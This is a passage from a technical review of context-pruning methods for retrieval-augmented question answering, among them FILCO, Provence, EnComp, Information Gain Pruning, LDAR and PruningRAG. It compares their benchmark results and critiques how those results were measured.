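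All three methods require the right answer or a claim to check, and the third also uses the answering model. Once trained, however, the filter receives only the question and the retrieved text.

The three labeling methods give different results for the false claim that people began to domesticate the horse around 2000 BC. String inclusion selects nothing, because the right answer is "REFUTES" and no sentence in the passage contains that word. Word overlap selects a sentence about chariot burials from around 2000 BC, which seems to confirm the claim. Probability gain selects the sentence that dates domestication to about 3500 BC. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, a 3-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 model scored 80.9% with string inclusion labels, 86.4% with word overlap labels and 95.8% with probability gain labels. On Natural Questions, where the answer is usually a phrase from the text, string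 inclusion did best.

FILCO raised the accuracy of small models. With one retrieved passage, exact match on Natural Questions rose by 4.3 points with FLAN-T5 and by 8.6 with Llama 2 7B. The respective gains were 1.1 and 0.2 points on TriviaQA, and 1.0 and 1.3 points of F1 on HotpotQA. With five passages, FILCO raised FLAN-T5's exact match on Natural Questions from 47.6% to 61.8%, while a filter that kept or dropped whole passages raised it to 52.9%.

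Wang, Araki and colleagues found that FILCO helped both when the top passage supported the answer and when it did not. With supporting passages, the gain must have come from cutting sentences around the evidence, because a filter that dropped only whole passages would have had nothing to remove.

These results probably overstate how much FILCO would help a ready-made model, because the researchers also fine-tuned the answering models on filtered text. The comparison is still fair, since they fine-tuned the comparison models on full passages. Picking the single best sentence is also a poor fit for questions that need two facts. On HotpotQA, the top search result came from a relevant article only 16.7% of the time, so the filter had little relevant evidence to discard.

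### Provence: a keep-or-drop label for every token

The best-known filter of this kind is Provence (Chirkova, Formal and colleagues, 2025), from Naver Labs Europe. It labels the text it is given instead of writing out the useful parts. Labelling is faster, can't introduce new words, and lets the filter keep any number of sentences, from none to all. Tang and colleagues still list Provence, along with FILCO, among the pruning methods in their November 2026 survey.

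Provence is a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a small model that reads text but does not generate it. It reads the question and one passage together and estimates the probability that each token in the passage is useful. It keeps whole sentences in which more than half of the tokens have a probability above a threshold, *T*, and deletes the rest.

Provence reads the whole passage, so it can use the surrounding text to identify the subject of a sentence such as "It opened at $7.16". Chirkova and colleagues always kept the passage's title in their tests so that the answering model could identify the subject of the remaining sentences.

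To train the filter, the researchers used 370,000 search queries from MS MARCO, a collection of queries and web pages. They cut the pages into passages of one to ten sentences and retrieved the top five for each query. Llama 3 8B then answered each query from each passage, citing the sentences it used by number or replying "No answer". The researchers labeled the cited sentences as text to keep and discarded any example where the model gave an answer without citing anything. The labels therefore reflect which sentences this one model used, though the trained filter runs without an answering model.

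A reranker also reads the question and a passage together, so Chirkova and colleagues started from a trained one and added a second output for the token labels. During training, they minimised

error on the token labels + 0.05 × (old relevance score − new relevance score)²

The second term preserves the model's ability to rank passages. The share of needed passages in the top five was 84.4% on Natural Questions, compared with 83.0% for the original reranker, and was unchanged on HotpotQA. A system that already reranks its results can therefore prune them with almost no extra computation. Removing about half the text also doubled the speed of the answering model when it handled many questions at once.

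In one of the paper's examples, the question is what goes on the bottom of shepherd's pie. The passage states that early cooks lined the dish with mashed potato. It then describes similar dishes, including one from Quebec with ground beef on the bottom. Provence kept only the sentence about mashed potato. LongLLMLingua, an earlier method that removes individual tokens, deleted that sentence and kept the one about ground beef.

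The main tests used Llama 2 7B with five retrieved passages, and another language model graded the answers. The table gives the percentage graded correct for the version that also reranks, with the share of text removed in brackets.

| Dataset | No pruning | *T* = 0.1 | *T* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 71.8 | 72.4 (62%) | 72.6 (76%) |
| HotpotQA | 57.0 | 56.7 (66%) | 56.0 (82%) |
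| TyDi QA | 73.9 | 70.5 (63%) | 73.6 (76%) |
| PopQA | 57.8 | 59.3 (69%) | 59.5 (76%) |
| SyllabusQA (course documents) | 52.9 | 49.8 (61%) | 51.0 (77%) |
| BioASQ (biomedical papers) | 80.7 | 80.6 (49%) | 80.3 (67%) |
| RGB (news) | 93.5 | 94.4 (61%) | 96.3 (69%) |

Filters that judge relevance could remove half to four-fifths of the text with little change in accuracy. Only the gain on PopQA is clearly more than noise, because that test has 14,000 questions, whereas RGB has 200. On TyDi QA and SyllabusQA, the stricter threshold removed more text but reduced accuracy less, so differences of two or three points on those datasets probably mean little. Filters that ignore the question did much worse. LLMLingua2, which deletes tokens that seem redundant regardless of the question, removed 74% of the text on Natural Questions and lowered accuracy from 71.8% to 59.5%.

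Chirkova and colleagues chose Llama 2 7B because a weaker model depends more on retrieved text, which makes the test harder for a filter. The result is therefore evidence that pruning doesn't always harm small models. They found similar results with stronger models, but the largest they list has only 10.7 billion parameters. The grades also don't separate wrong answers from "I don't know", so the test can't show whether Provence reduced hallucination.

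### Newer filters on the same retrieved text

*XProvence* (Mohamed, Elhoseiny and colleagues, January 2026) extended Provence to more than 100 languages. With an 8-billion-parameter answering model, it removed 40% to 60% of the text on two Wikipedia-based datasets without lowering the score. It could remove less on two other datasets that supply a correct passage for each question, because more of that text is useful.

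A stronger successor is *EnComp* (Do, Tran and colleagues, 2026), a filter with 395 million parameters. For each sentence in a passage, it estimates how much harder the question would be to answer if that sentence were missing. During training, the researchers remove each sentence in turn and measure the change in the filter's estimate of whether the passage can answer the question. The filter learns to predict that change from the full passage, so in use it reads each passage only once. It first drops passages that seem to contain no evidence, then keeps the highest-scoring sentences from the rest.

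Do and colleagues compared it with Provence and with AttnComp, which selects text by the attention weights of an 8-billion-parameter model. Each filter received the same 20 passages per question. The table shows the change in exact match, in points, for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B compared with reading all 20 passages.

| Filter and answering model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Average |
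|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provence, 8B | −3.0 | −1.7 | −1.1 | −3.1 | +0.7 | −1.6 |
| Provence, 70B | −2.1 | −2.2 | −2.8 | −4.5 | −1.5 | −2.6 |
| AttnComp, 8B | −3.1 | −1.1 | +0.9 | −3.0 | +0.9 | −1.1 |
| AttnComp, 70B | −1.5 | −0.7 | −0.3 | +2.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| EnComp, 8B | −1.0 | −1.4 | +2.1 | +0.6 | +1.3 | +0.3 |
| EnComp, 70B | −1.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 | +1.6 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

EnComp kept 12% to 20% of the text and roughly preserved accuracy, so it is useful for saving computation, but it did not improve the answers much. Its largest gain was with the 8B model on HotpotQA, which also supplied its training data.

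Provence did worse here than in its own trial. The two trials differ in the number of passages, the search method, the answering models and the scoring, so it's hard to tell which differences matter. With four times as many passages, there is more irrelevant text to remove but also more chance that the filter removes something useful. Exact match may also be harsher than a model's grade if pruning changes how the answer is worded.

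Model size has no consistent effect in this table. Provence and EnComp had a slightly more favorable effect on the 8B model, and AttnComp had a more favorable effect on the 70B one. This differs from what Yoran and colleagues found, perhaps because their filter left the model with no text whenever it rejected a passage. The newer filters usually leave some text from the 20 passages, so the small model need not rely entirely on its own knowledge, and it may benefit more than the large one from the shorter prompt.

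### When a question needs several passages

Filters lose needed text most often on multi-step questions. *Provence* includes a comparison with DSLR, a filter that scores each sentence separately. On PopQA, which has single-step questions, DSLR removed 76% of the text and accuracy was 57.9%, compared with 57.8% without pruning. On HotpotQA, which has multi-step questions, it removed the same share and accuracy fell from 57.0% to 52.9%.

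Shapley Context Pruning, by Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, tries to solve this by scoring a sentence in combination with others. A small network learns to estimate the value of any set of sentences for a question. The filter then adds the sentences one at a time in a random order, notes how much each one raises the estimate, and averages the results over 50 random orders. In game theory, the average over all possible orders is the Shapley value:

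*φ*(*i*) = average over all orders of [*v*(earlier sentences plus *i*) − *v*(earlier sentences)]

Here *v* is the estimated value of a set. If two sentences state the same fact, each gets credit in the half of the orders where it comes before the other. If they are useful only together, each gets credit in the half where it comes after the other.

Chen and colleagues tested the filters with GPT-5.4 as the answering model, by far the strongest in any of these trials. Each filter removed about half the text. The figures are exact match in percent:

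| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 79.1 | 85.9 | 53.3 |
| Shapley Context Pruning | 77.4 | 85.2 | 46.6 |
| Provence (a public rebuild) | 75.6 | 78.5 | 46.3 |
| BM25 | 73.4 | 76.7 | 37.2 |

Every filter lowered accuracy on every dataset. The losses were largest on MuSiQue, whose questions take two to four steps. In the trial by Do and colleagues, MuSiQue scores barely changed, but they were at most 10% even without pruning. The search had probably missed most of the evidence, leaving little for a filter to remove. Chen and colleagues' texts included the labeled evidence, so their test better measures how much evidence filters discard. However, they ran it only once, and a fixed cut of one half puts Provence at a disadvantage because it normally adjusts how much it removes.

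In the same paper, GPT-5.4 also grades answers to HotpotQA, and those grades are hard to believe. The average grade it gives its own answers rises from 0.589 without pruning to 0.734 when half the text is deleted at random. But the paper reports that 79.1% of its answers without pruning matched the reference exactly, and an exact match should get a good grade. For the three other answering models, random deletion lowered the grade by 19 to 28 points.

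An older experiment gives an idea of how many mistakes a filter can afford. Deng and colleagues gave their 6-billion-parameter model all the documents for a question, only the needed ones, or only the distractors, and measured F1:

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 54.8 | 51.0 | 35.5 |
| Needed documents only | 64.1 | 65.4 | 52.3 |
| Distractors only | 26.8 | 22.5 | 8.4 |

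Suppose a filter removes every distractor but loses needed text on some questions, where the score drops to the level in the last row. It would break even if this happened on 25% of HotpotQA questions, 34% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions or 38% of MuSiQue questions. With two needed documents per question, staying within the 25% limit on HotpotQA means keeping each one about 87% of the time. Real filters also leave some distractors in, which lowers these limits. Deng and colleagues treated a lost document as the worse mistake, so they trained their filter to score needed documents above the cut-off by a margin. A model such as GPT-5.4 is probably less affected by distractors, so a filter would have to lose needed text on even fewer questions to break even.

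### How often the trials measure lost evidence

A filter's recall, the share of needed text that it keeps, would directly show how much evidence it loses. Final accuracy can hide this loss if removing distractors makes up for it. The same filter could then appear to have no effect on accuracy with one answering model but lower it with another.

Few papers report recall. Of the six filters described here in most detail, only Shapley Context Pruning has main results that compare the filter's choices with supporting sentences labeled by people. Wang, Araki and colleagues instead report precision, measured as the share of words in the filtered text that also occur in the answer. Do and colleagues trained EnComp on HotpotQA's labeled sentences, but their main results don't show how many of those sentences it keeps.

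In an artificial test, Chirkova and colleagues wrote five questions and planted the answers in 100 Wikipedia passages, sometimes split over two sentences, as in "Experiments were conducted using a library. Its name is Bergen." Provence usually kept only the planted sentences, but it missed them more often at the very beginning or end of a passage, where its training data had few useful sentences. A planted answer is much easier to recognise than the first step of a real two-step question, so the test gives little evidence of how Provence handles HotpotQA.

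Agreement with relevance labels is an unreliable guide to answer quality, even when people made the labels. On MuSiQue, Chen and colleagues found that their filter ranked a supporting sentence above an irrelevant one 94.6% of the time, compared with 74.4% for Provence. But the versions trained on MuSiQue led to at most 44.1% exact match, below Provence's 46.3%. MuSiQue labels whole paragraphs, so every filler sentence in a needed paragraph counts as evidence, and the filter had learned to keep the filler too. A version trained on other data reached 46.6% exact match.

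## Trials of filters scored by the answering model

A relevance filter gives a passage the same score regardless of which model will answer, but different models benefit from different passages. Some filters therefore have the answering model score the passages. *Less is More for RAG* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple version called Information Gain Pruning (IGP), which keeps a passage only if it makes the model more certain of what to write. IGP needs no training or labeled data, only the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens.

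### How the score works

The model first answers the question without any text. It always picks the most probable next token and stops after at most 32 tokens. At each step, the filter takes the *K* most probable candidates (128 in the main tests), rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and computes their entropy:

*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ)

Entropy is zero if one candidate has all the probability and log *K* if all the candidates are equally likely, so dividing it by log *K* gives a number between 0 and 1. The normalised uncertainty is the average of these numbers over the whole answer.

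The model then answers again for each retrieved passage, with only that passage in the prompt. The passage's score is:

information gain = uncertainty without the passage − uncertainty with it

IGP sorts the passages by this score, deletes those below a threshold, and keeps at most a fixed number of the rest.

The example below uses the earlier question of who plays Jason on *General Hospital*. Its numbers are invented, *K* is reduced to 4, and each answer is two tokens long.

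| Passage in the prompt | Model's answer | First token | Second token | Uncertainty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Steve Burton | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.80 | |
| Says that Burton plays Jason | Steve Burton | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.27 | +0.53 |
| Lists the whole cast | Steve Burton | 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.88 | −0.08 |
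| Describes the actor Jason Gerhardt | Jason Gerhardt | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.27 | +0.53 |

In the first row, the entropy of the first token is 1.28, using natural logarithms. Dividing by log 4, or 1.39, gives 0.92. The same calculation gives 0.68 for the second token, and the average is 0.80. With a threshold of 0.05, the filter deletes the cast list and keeps the passage about Burton. It also keeps the passage about Gerhardt, because the score depends on how certain the model is, not whether it is right.

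### Results on five datasets

Song and colleagues tested IGP mainly with Qwen 2.5 7B and BM25 search over Wikipedia. The table shows averages over Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA, SQuAD (a reading comprehension set) and AmbigQA (questions with more than one valid reading). "Tokens" is the length of the final prompt.

| Method | One passage allowed: F1 | Tokens | Five passages allowed: F1 | Tokens |
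|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 order | 0.221 | 217 | 0.288 | 837 |
| Relevance reranker | 0.274 | 216 | 0.286 | 837 |
| Sorted by information gain, no threshold | 0.249 | 216 | 0.288 | 837 |
| IGP, threshold 0 | 0.282 | 191 | 0.310 | 511 |
| IGP, threshold 0.05 | 0.312 | 115 | 0.322 | 203 |

With five passages allowed, the stricter threshold raised F1 from 0.288 to 0.322 and cut the prompt by three-quarters. The results were similar with Contriever, a dense retriever, in place of BM25, and filtering raised F1 from 0.236 to 0.282.

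When five passages were allowed, reordering them without deleting any changed almost nothing. Prompt lengths are identical for every reranker, so the search apparently supplied only five candidates, and each method put the same five into the prompt in a different order. The result could hardly have been different, so it is weak support for Song and colleagues' conclusion that the gains come from deletion. With one passage allowed, reordering helped considerably, and the ordinary relevance reranker did better than sorting by information gain (0.274 against 0.249). Information gain is therefore a worse way to pick the best passage, and IGP's advantage comes from the threshold.

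The token savings also leave out the computation needed for scoring. To score five passages, the model reads each of them once, which takes about 775 tokens, and writes six trial answers. In total, it reads more text than it would without a filter. Song and colleagues point out that the model can generate the trial answers in parallel, and that other methods that use the model as a scorer need about as much computation.

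### Questions left without any passage

The stricter threshold must often delete every passage. Song and colleagues do not report how often, but their prompt lengths allow an estimate. Going from one BM25 passage to five adds 620 tokens, so a passage averages about 155 tokens. Subtracting that from the one-passage prompt leaves about 61 tokens for the prompt without any passage. With one passage allowed and a threshold of 0.05, the average prompt has 115 tokens, 54 more than the prompt without a passage. That is 35% of a passage, so if the surviving passages are of average length, roughly two-thirds of the questions got no passage.

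Allowing up to five passages doesn't change which ones pass the threshold, so about two-thirds of the questions would still get none, and the rest would get an average of 2.6 each.

The same estimate for each dataset, with one passage allowed, gives:

| Dataset | Questions without a passage (estimate) | F1 with one BM25 passage | F1 with IGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 72% | 0.149 | 0.253 |
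| TriviaQA | 78% | 0.430 | 0.513 |
| PopQA | 49% | 0.169 | 0.228 |
| SQuAD | 59% | 0.164 | 0.235 |
| AmbigQA | 69% | 0.191 | 0.334 |

F1 rose most on the three datasets where the filter removed all the retrieved text for the most questions. This suggests that part of the gain comes from letting the model answer from memory. Testing the same model closed-book would show whether it does, but the paper includes no such results.

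Qwen 2.5 7B may do about as well with no retrieved text as with one BM25 passage. In the *Search-R1* trials, its closed-book exact match on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA was only 1.5 to 2.9 points below the F1 shown here for one BM25 passage, and its closed-book F1 would be at least as high as its exact match. This comparison is rough because the prompts differed.

The model's memory can't explain the whole gain. Song and colleagues allowed one passage and raised the threshold step by step. F1 rose on all five datasets, peaked near 0.05 and then fell. If the passages that passed at 0.05 had been useless, removing more of them would have done no harm. Raising the threshold until no passage passed would also have provided the missing closed-book score.

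The prompt may also account for some of the gain. It tells the model to answer using only the information in the documents, so a model given an irrelevant passage may decline to answer, as in Fasolino's test, and score zero. With no passage, it may guess instead, and some guesses are right. This would raise F1, but it might also increase the number of false answers, and the paper doesn't report a hallucination rate.

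### Relevance and usefulness

Song and colleagues also argue that relevance is a poor guide to which passages help. They took 2,724 questions from Natural Questions that had relevance labels and compared F1 with NDCG, a standard measure of how close to the top a method ranks the relevant passages.

| Method | One passage: NDCG | F1 | Five passages: NDCG | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 order | 0.052 | 0.176 | 0.082 | 0.230 |
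| Relevance reranker | 0.092 | 0.221 | 0.101 | 0.230 |
| IGP, threshold 0 | 0.072 | 0.240 | 0.084 | 0.254 |
| IGP, threshold 0.05 | 0.042 | 0.261 | 0.046 | 0.268 |

The strictest filter has the lowest NDCG and the highest F1. Across all seven methods they compared, the rank correlation between the two measures, calculated from their scores, is only 0.1 with one passage and −0.5 with five. (A value of 1 would mean that both measures put the methods in the same order, and −1 the reverse order.)

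These correlations depend heavily on IGP. A method that supplies no passage presumably gets an NDCG of zero for that question, so IGP's low score doesn't show that it prefers irrelevant passages. Without the two versions of IGP, the correlation with one passage is 0.9, so among methods that always supply a passage, more relevant choices were nearly always more useful. With five passages, the remaining methods differ by at most 0.003 in F1, too little for their order to mean anything. The top BM25 passage counted as relevant for only about 5% of the questions, so the test also shows little about how much relevance helps when the search works.

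Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence for a mismatch. On Natural Questions and a set of MS MARCO queries, only about half of the passages that people had marked as evidence were useful to a given model by the paper's definition. Part of the gap comes from questions that the model could already answer. Llama 3.1 8B got 36% of Natural Questions right without any passages. The human-marked passages that helped a model also tended to have lower perplexity, which means that the model could predict their wording more easily.

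Models often fail to identify the passages that will help them. Zhang and colleagues asked four models to pick the useful passages from 20 search results, and the best method matched the truly useful set with an F1 of only 50% to 54%. Each model also answered best with passages that a stronger model had chosen. These results count against the idea that the answering model is the best judge of what it needs, but they may not apply to IGP, which measures uncertainty instead of asking the model to judge passages in words or rank them.

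### Model size

Song and colleagues tested whether IGP, a filter that often leaves a model with no text, hurts small models. They used Natural Questions, allowing at most one BM25 passage, with Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 models from 1 to 8 billion. IGP raised F1 at every size in both families, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B with IGP scored higher than the 7B model without it.

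However, the 7B model's score of 0.149 with the single BM25 passage was easy to beat, since the same model scored 0.214 with five passages. The comparison therefore mainly shows how much a bad passage lowers the score, not that a filter can replace most of a model's parameters.

With IGP, F1 rose steadily with model size. Without it, F1 could rise more slowly, so the larger models probably gained more from the filter, as they would if it often makes a model rely on its own knowledge. But even the smallest models gained, unlike the one-billion-parameter model in the PruningRAG trials. Each model scored its own passages, so a small model that was uncertain without retrieved text may have kept more of it. Song and colleagues don't report prompt lengths by model size, which would settle this.

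The sweep tests pruning only where it is most likely to help, when a weak search returns a single passage that is usually the wrong one. It doesn't test how well a small model answers when the search returns good passages and the filter deletes some of them.

### Confident wrong answers

The invented passage about Jason Gerhardt shows the main weakness of the method. Song and colleagues acknowledge that misleading text can make a model more certain, and suggest also checking the sources or the finished answer.

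Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, measured how retrieved text changes a model's uncertainty. They used Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B and estimated uncertainty from ten sampled answers per question, so their values are on a different scale from IGP's. On PopQA, even a deliberately irrelevant passage lowered Mistral's average uncertainty from 1.51 to 0.94, and the right passage lowered it to 0.51. A positive information gain may therefore mean only that a passage was added, relevant or not, which could be why IGP did better with a threshold of 0.05 than with zero.

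In their results for Llama 2 and Contriever on PopQA, uncertainty fell in 88% of the cases where the text turned a wrong answer right, but also in 62% of the cases where it turned a right answer wrong. A filter with a threshold of zero would thus discard 12% of the helpful text and keep 62% of the harmful text. By the break-even rule, such a filter raises accuracy if *h* is more than about a third of *g* (0.12/0.38). Mallen and colleagues' figures for GPT-3 on the same dataset put *h* at 10% and *g* at 17%, a ratio well above a third, so even this crude filter could be worth using.

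A higher threshold should separate the two cases better, because uncertainty fell by an average of 1.12 when the text corrected an answer and 0.45 when it spoiled one. Soudani and colleagues got a further improvement by adjusting the uncertainty score according to whether a separate fact-checking model judged that the text supported the answer. With one of their uncertainty measures, the chance that a wrong answer scored as more uncertain than a right one rose from 64% to 72% on PopQA. But the fact-checking model checks only whether the text supports the answer, so it would not catch an answer taken from a false passage.

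In *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026) tested how well the drop in uncertainty predicts how much an answer actually improves. They gave the models five passages together and measured uncertainty by the most uncertain token in each answer instead of the average. For Falcon 3 10B and Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation with the improvement ranged from about zero to 0.56, depending on the model, the dataset and how they graded the answers. The values near zero all came from Llama.

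A trained predictor given the question, the passages and both answers did better in every setting, with correlations from 0.45 to 0.89. It takes a lot of computation, because the model has to write one answer with the text and another without it before the system can choose between them. Dado and colleagues therefore also trained a predictor on the model's internal state just before it starts to answer. This predictor's correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.61. It doesn't need any written answers, but it does require access to the model's internals.

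Another way around the problem is to use the right answers during training. *InfoGain-RAG* (2025) measures how much each passage raises the model's confidence in the correct answer, then trains a reranker on those scores. The Gerhardt passage would score badly because it lowers the model's confidence in "Steve Burton". The trained reranker doesn't need the right answer or repeated calls to the answering model, but it has to recognise such passages from their text alone.

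### Learning how much text a model can handle

IGP scores one passage at a time, so it can't detect passages that do harm only in combination. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that a model could answer correctly from each of several passages alone but still get the question wrong when given all of them. The paper's system, LDAR, learns how much text to give a particular model.

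LDAR selects passages with a small network that receives only their similarity scores to the question, not their text. The network chooses a lower and an upper limit on the ranked list, and the passages between them go into the prompt. During training, the answering model answers from those passages, and the network becomes more likely to repeat choices that led to a right answer. Shim and colleagues first had the network select each passage separately, but there were too many possible combinations, and it kept nearly every passage.

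They trained a separate network for each answering model and task. The tests used LaRA, a benchmark of questions about novels, financial statements and research papers, some of them close to 128,000 tokens long. These are the results for the reasoning questions at that length:

| Model | Accuracy with the full text | Accuracy with LDAR | Share of text kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7% | 55.5% | 19% |
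| Qwen3 4B | 67.3% | 68.8% | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41.5% | 64.9% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.6% | 59.6% | 36% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 32.5% | 59.7% | 5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.4% | 80.5% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 80.5% | 84.4% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.3% | 83.1% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.5% | 83.1% | 52% |

All nine models did better with less text, and the three that did worst with the full text gained the most. LDAR kept half the text for a 4-billion-parameter model but only a twentieth for one three times as large, so the share it kept did not track model size. How well a model handles a long prompt seems to matter more, and this differs between model families and has improved in newer small models.

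Each test had fairly few questions, so small differences mean little. Mistral's result on questions that compare different parts of a document is also hard to believe. Mistral got 46.3% right with LDAR, using only 0.6% of the text, or one or two passages, but 9.7% right with the single most similar passage.

The upper limit lets LDAR leave out the passages most similar to the question, which ordinary filters almost never do. It sometimes did this for Qwen 2.5 7B when all the similarity scores were low. Shim and colleagues found that the top-ranked passage could be a distractor in such cases, which fits what Amiraz and colleagues found: irrelevant passages distract more when they rank high. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, LDAR never left out the top passages in the 100 cases Shim and colleagues examined.

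LDAR also worked on datasets it had not been trained on. On long versions of Natural Questions, it raised the average accuracy of the five open models from 37.4% with the full text to 49.2%, and that of the four commercial models from 59.0% to 61.0%. A standard system that kept only five reranked passages raised the average of the smaller open models to 41.0% but lowered that of the commercial models to 45.0%.

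Unlike IGP, LDAR doesn't call the answering model to score passages, so it is fast once trained. On one task, the open models averaged 3.9 seconds per question with LDAR and 15.4 with the full text. But LDAR needs training questions with known answers, and its choices depend on what the training rewards. LaRA includes questions that the text can't answer, where the model should decline. When Shim and colleagues trained LDAR on those, it learned to retrieve almost nothing, because a model with no text nearly always declines. They used the version trained on finding facts instead. With that version, the open models correctly declined 64.3% of the time at the longest length, compared with 49.5% with the full text and 84.9% with only the most similar passage.

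## Trials of pruning whole knowledge sources, on four model sizes

PruningRAG chooses among knowledge sources before it looks at any passage, as the Funko example showed. Yu and colleagues first posted the work in September 2024 and tested the method on models with 70, 8, 3 and 1 billion parameters. Only the 1B model became less accurate, which is one of the main reasons to suspect that pruning removes knowledge that small models need.

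### The sources in CRAG

CRAG's questions cover finance, sports, music, movies and an open category. Besides the web pages, Yang and colleagues supply 38 simulated data services that look up records on 2.6 million entities. Some entities have similar names, such as "phantom" and "phantom of the opera", so a lookup can return the wrong record.

The subject of a question is a good predictor of which source will help. In finance, 42% of the questions have answers that change within seconds, and another 20% have answers that change as often as daily. None of the movie answers change within seconds, and 76% never change. Yang and colleagues also estimate that the fifty pages from web search contain the answer for 93% of the questions that people wrote from web content, but for only 74% of those built from the records.

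The two kinds of source also affect hallucination differently. When Yang and colleagues added the data services to five web pages, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.3% and its hallucination rate fell from 28.2% to 25.1%. When they increased the number of pages from five to fifty, accuracy rose again, to 43.6%, but the hallucination rate also rose, to 30.1%. Llama 3 70B showed the same pattern. Yang and colleagues attribute this difference to the data services' short, precise replies.

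### A fixed rule for each subject

PruningRAG grew out of an entry that took second place in two of the three tasks in the KDD Cup 2024, a competition based on CRAG. *Revisiting the Solution of Meta KDD Cup 2024* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team chose the entry's sources by hand. The entry used only web pages for open questions, only the data services for sports and finance, and both for movies and music. By CRAG's question counts, this rule removes the web pages for 42% of the questions.

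Two classifiers built on Llama 3 8B identified each question's subject and how fast its answer changes. If a question about movies, music or an open subject had a fast-changing answer, the system replaced the model's answer with "I don't know", because it had no live data for those subjects.

Using Llama 3 70B to answer, with five web pages and the data services as sources, the entry got 46.75% of questions right and 15.54% wrong, for a score of 31.2. The same model without retrieved text and the organizers' basic retrieval system both scored about −7. Ouyang and colleagues did not test the rule for choosing sources separately, so some of the improvement may come from the forced refusals. They also remark that a system could get a satisfactory score by answering "I don't know" to everything. Such a system would score 0, about 7 points above both baselines.

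### How PruningRAG picks and searches its sources

PruningRAG replaces the fixed rule with a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which filters out unsuitable sources for each question. Yu and colleagues note that for some questions neither source is suitable, and the answering model then has to rely on what it learned in training.

Training such a picker requires labeling the right sources for each question. The labels could follow the question's subject, or they could come from having a model answer from each source and recording when it was right, in which case they would depend on the model used. The team's code page, USTCAGI's *PruningRAG*, describes one classifier for the subject and one for how fast the answer changes, both built on Llama 3.1 8B, but not whether any model's answers went into the labels, or which model's.

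It is also unclear which questions Yu and colleagues used to train the picker. They write that they trained it on CRAG's official training set and tested it on the validation set, but CRAG has no training set. Yang and colleagues divided the questions into validation, public test and private test sets, and released the first two, which total 2,706 questions. The public test set has 1,335 questions, which leaves 1,371 for validation, the same number that Yu and colleagues tested on. They presumably trained the picker on the 1,335 public test questions.

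For the competition entry, Ouyang and colleagues trained their classifiers on a random 80% of the CRAG questions. If PruningRAG reused those classifiers, they had already been trained on most of the test questions and their labels, and the results would overstate how well the picker works at every model size.

Once the picker has chosen, the system searches what is left. For web pages, the base version works as in the Funko example. The version on the code page has more stages:

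1. BM25 picks the best 50 blocks of 1,024 tokens each.
2. A dense retriever picks ten passages of 256 tokens from those blocks.
3. A reranker keeps the best three.

In the paper's test, the BM25 stage cut the time per question from 33.5 to 3.3 seconds and left accuracy at about 33%. (The table reverses the two times, but the text is clear that this stage saves time.) Keeping more passages raised accuracy at first, but accuracy then leveled off and fell, while hallucination kept rising.

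To query the data services, the system matches names in the question to those in the records, for example by converting a company's name into its stock symbol, and works out which dates words like "yesterday" refer to. Hand-written rules then choose which services to call. According to the code page, Llama 3 70B picks out the names. If Yu and colleagues used it with every answering model, the 1B model got its data with help from a model 70 times its size.

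When Ouyang and colleagues removed one of these lookup steps, name matching, from their entry, accuracy fell from 46.75% to 32.31%. The hallucination rate also fell, from 15.54% to 10.87%, because the model answered "I don't know" far more often. A lower hallucination rate after pruning therefore doesn't prove that the pruned text was misleading.

### Choosing sources or using them all

Yu and colleagues compared the picker with several fixed choices, using Llama 3.1 8B as the answering model. The hallucination rates below are derived from the accuracy and the score. All figures are percentages except the score, which is in points.

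| What the model may use | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric knowledge only | 17.94 | 18.30 | −0.36 |
| Web pages | 24.80 | 22.69 | 2.11 |
| Data service | 32.38 | 11.67 | 20.71 |
| Web pages and data service | 39.97 | 22.32 | 17.65 |
| Parametric knowledge and data service | 40.55 | 18.30 | 22.25 |
| Parametric knowledge, web pages and data service | 45.73 | 31.36 | 14.37 |
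| Sources picked for each question | 44.56 | 21.23 | 23.33 |

Using everything was the most accurate method. It got about 16 more questions right than the picker, but also about 139 more wrong, so its score is nine points lower. By the rule *L* > *x*/*y*, the picker is better when a wrong answer loses more than about 0.12 points.

It is less clear that the system needs a picker. A fixed choice that never uses the web pages, but lets the model add its own knowledge to the data service's reply, scores only 1.1 points below the picker. The picker's share of right answers is 4.0 points higher, but its share of wrong answers is also 2.9 points higher, so the fixed choice would score higher if a wrong answer lost more than about 1.4 times what a right answer earns.

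Asking the model first and searching only if it couldn't answer worked badly, scoring 6.64 with both sources available as a fallback. This method runs no search when the model is confidently wrong.

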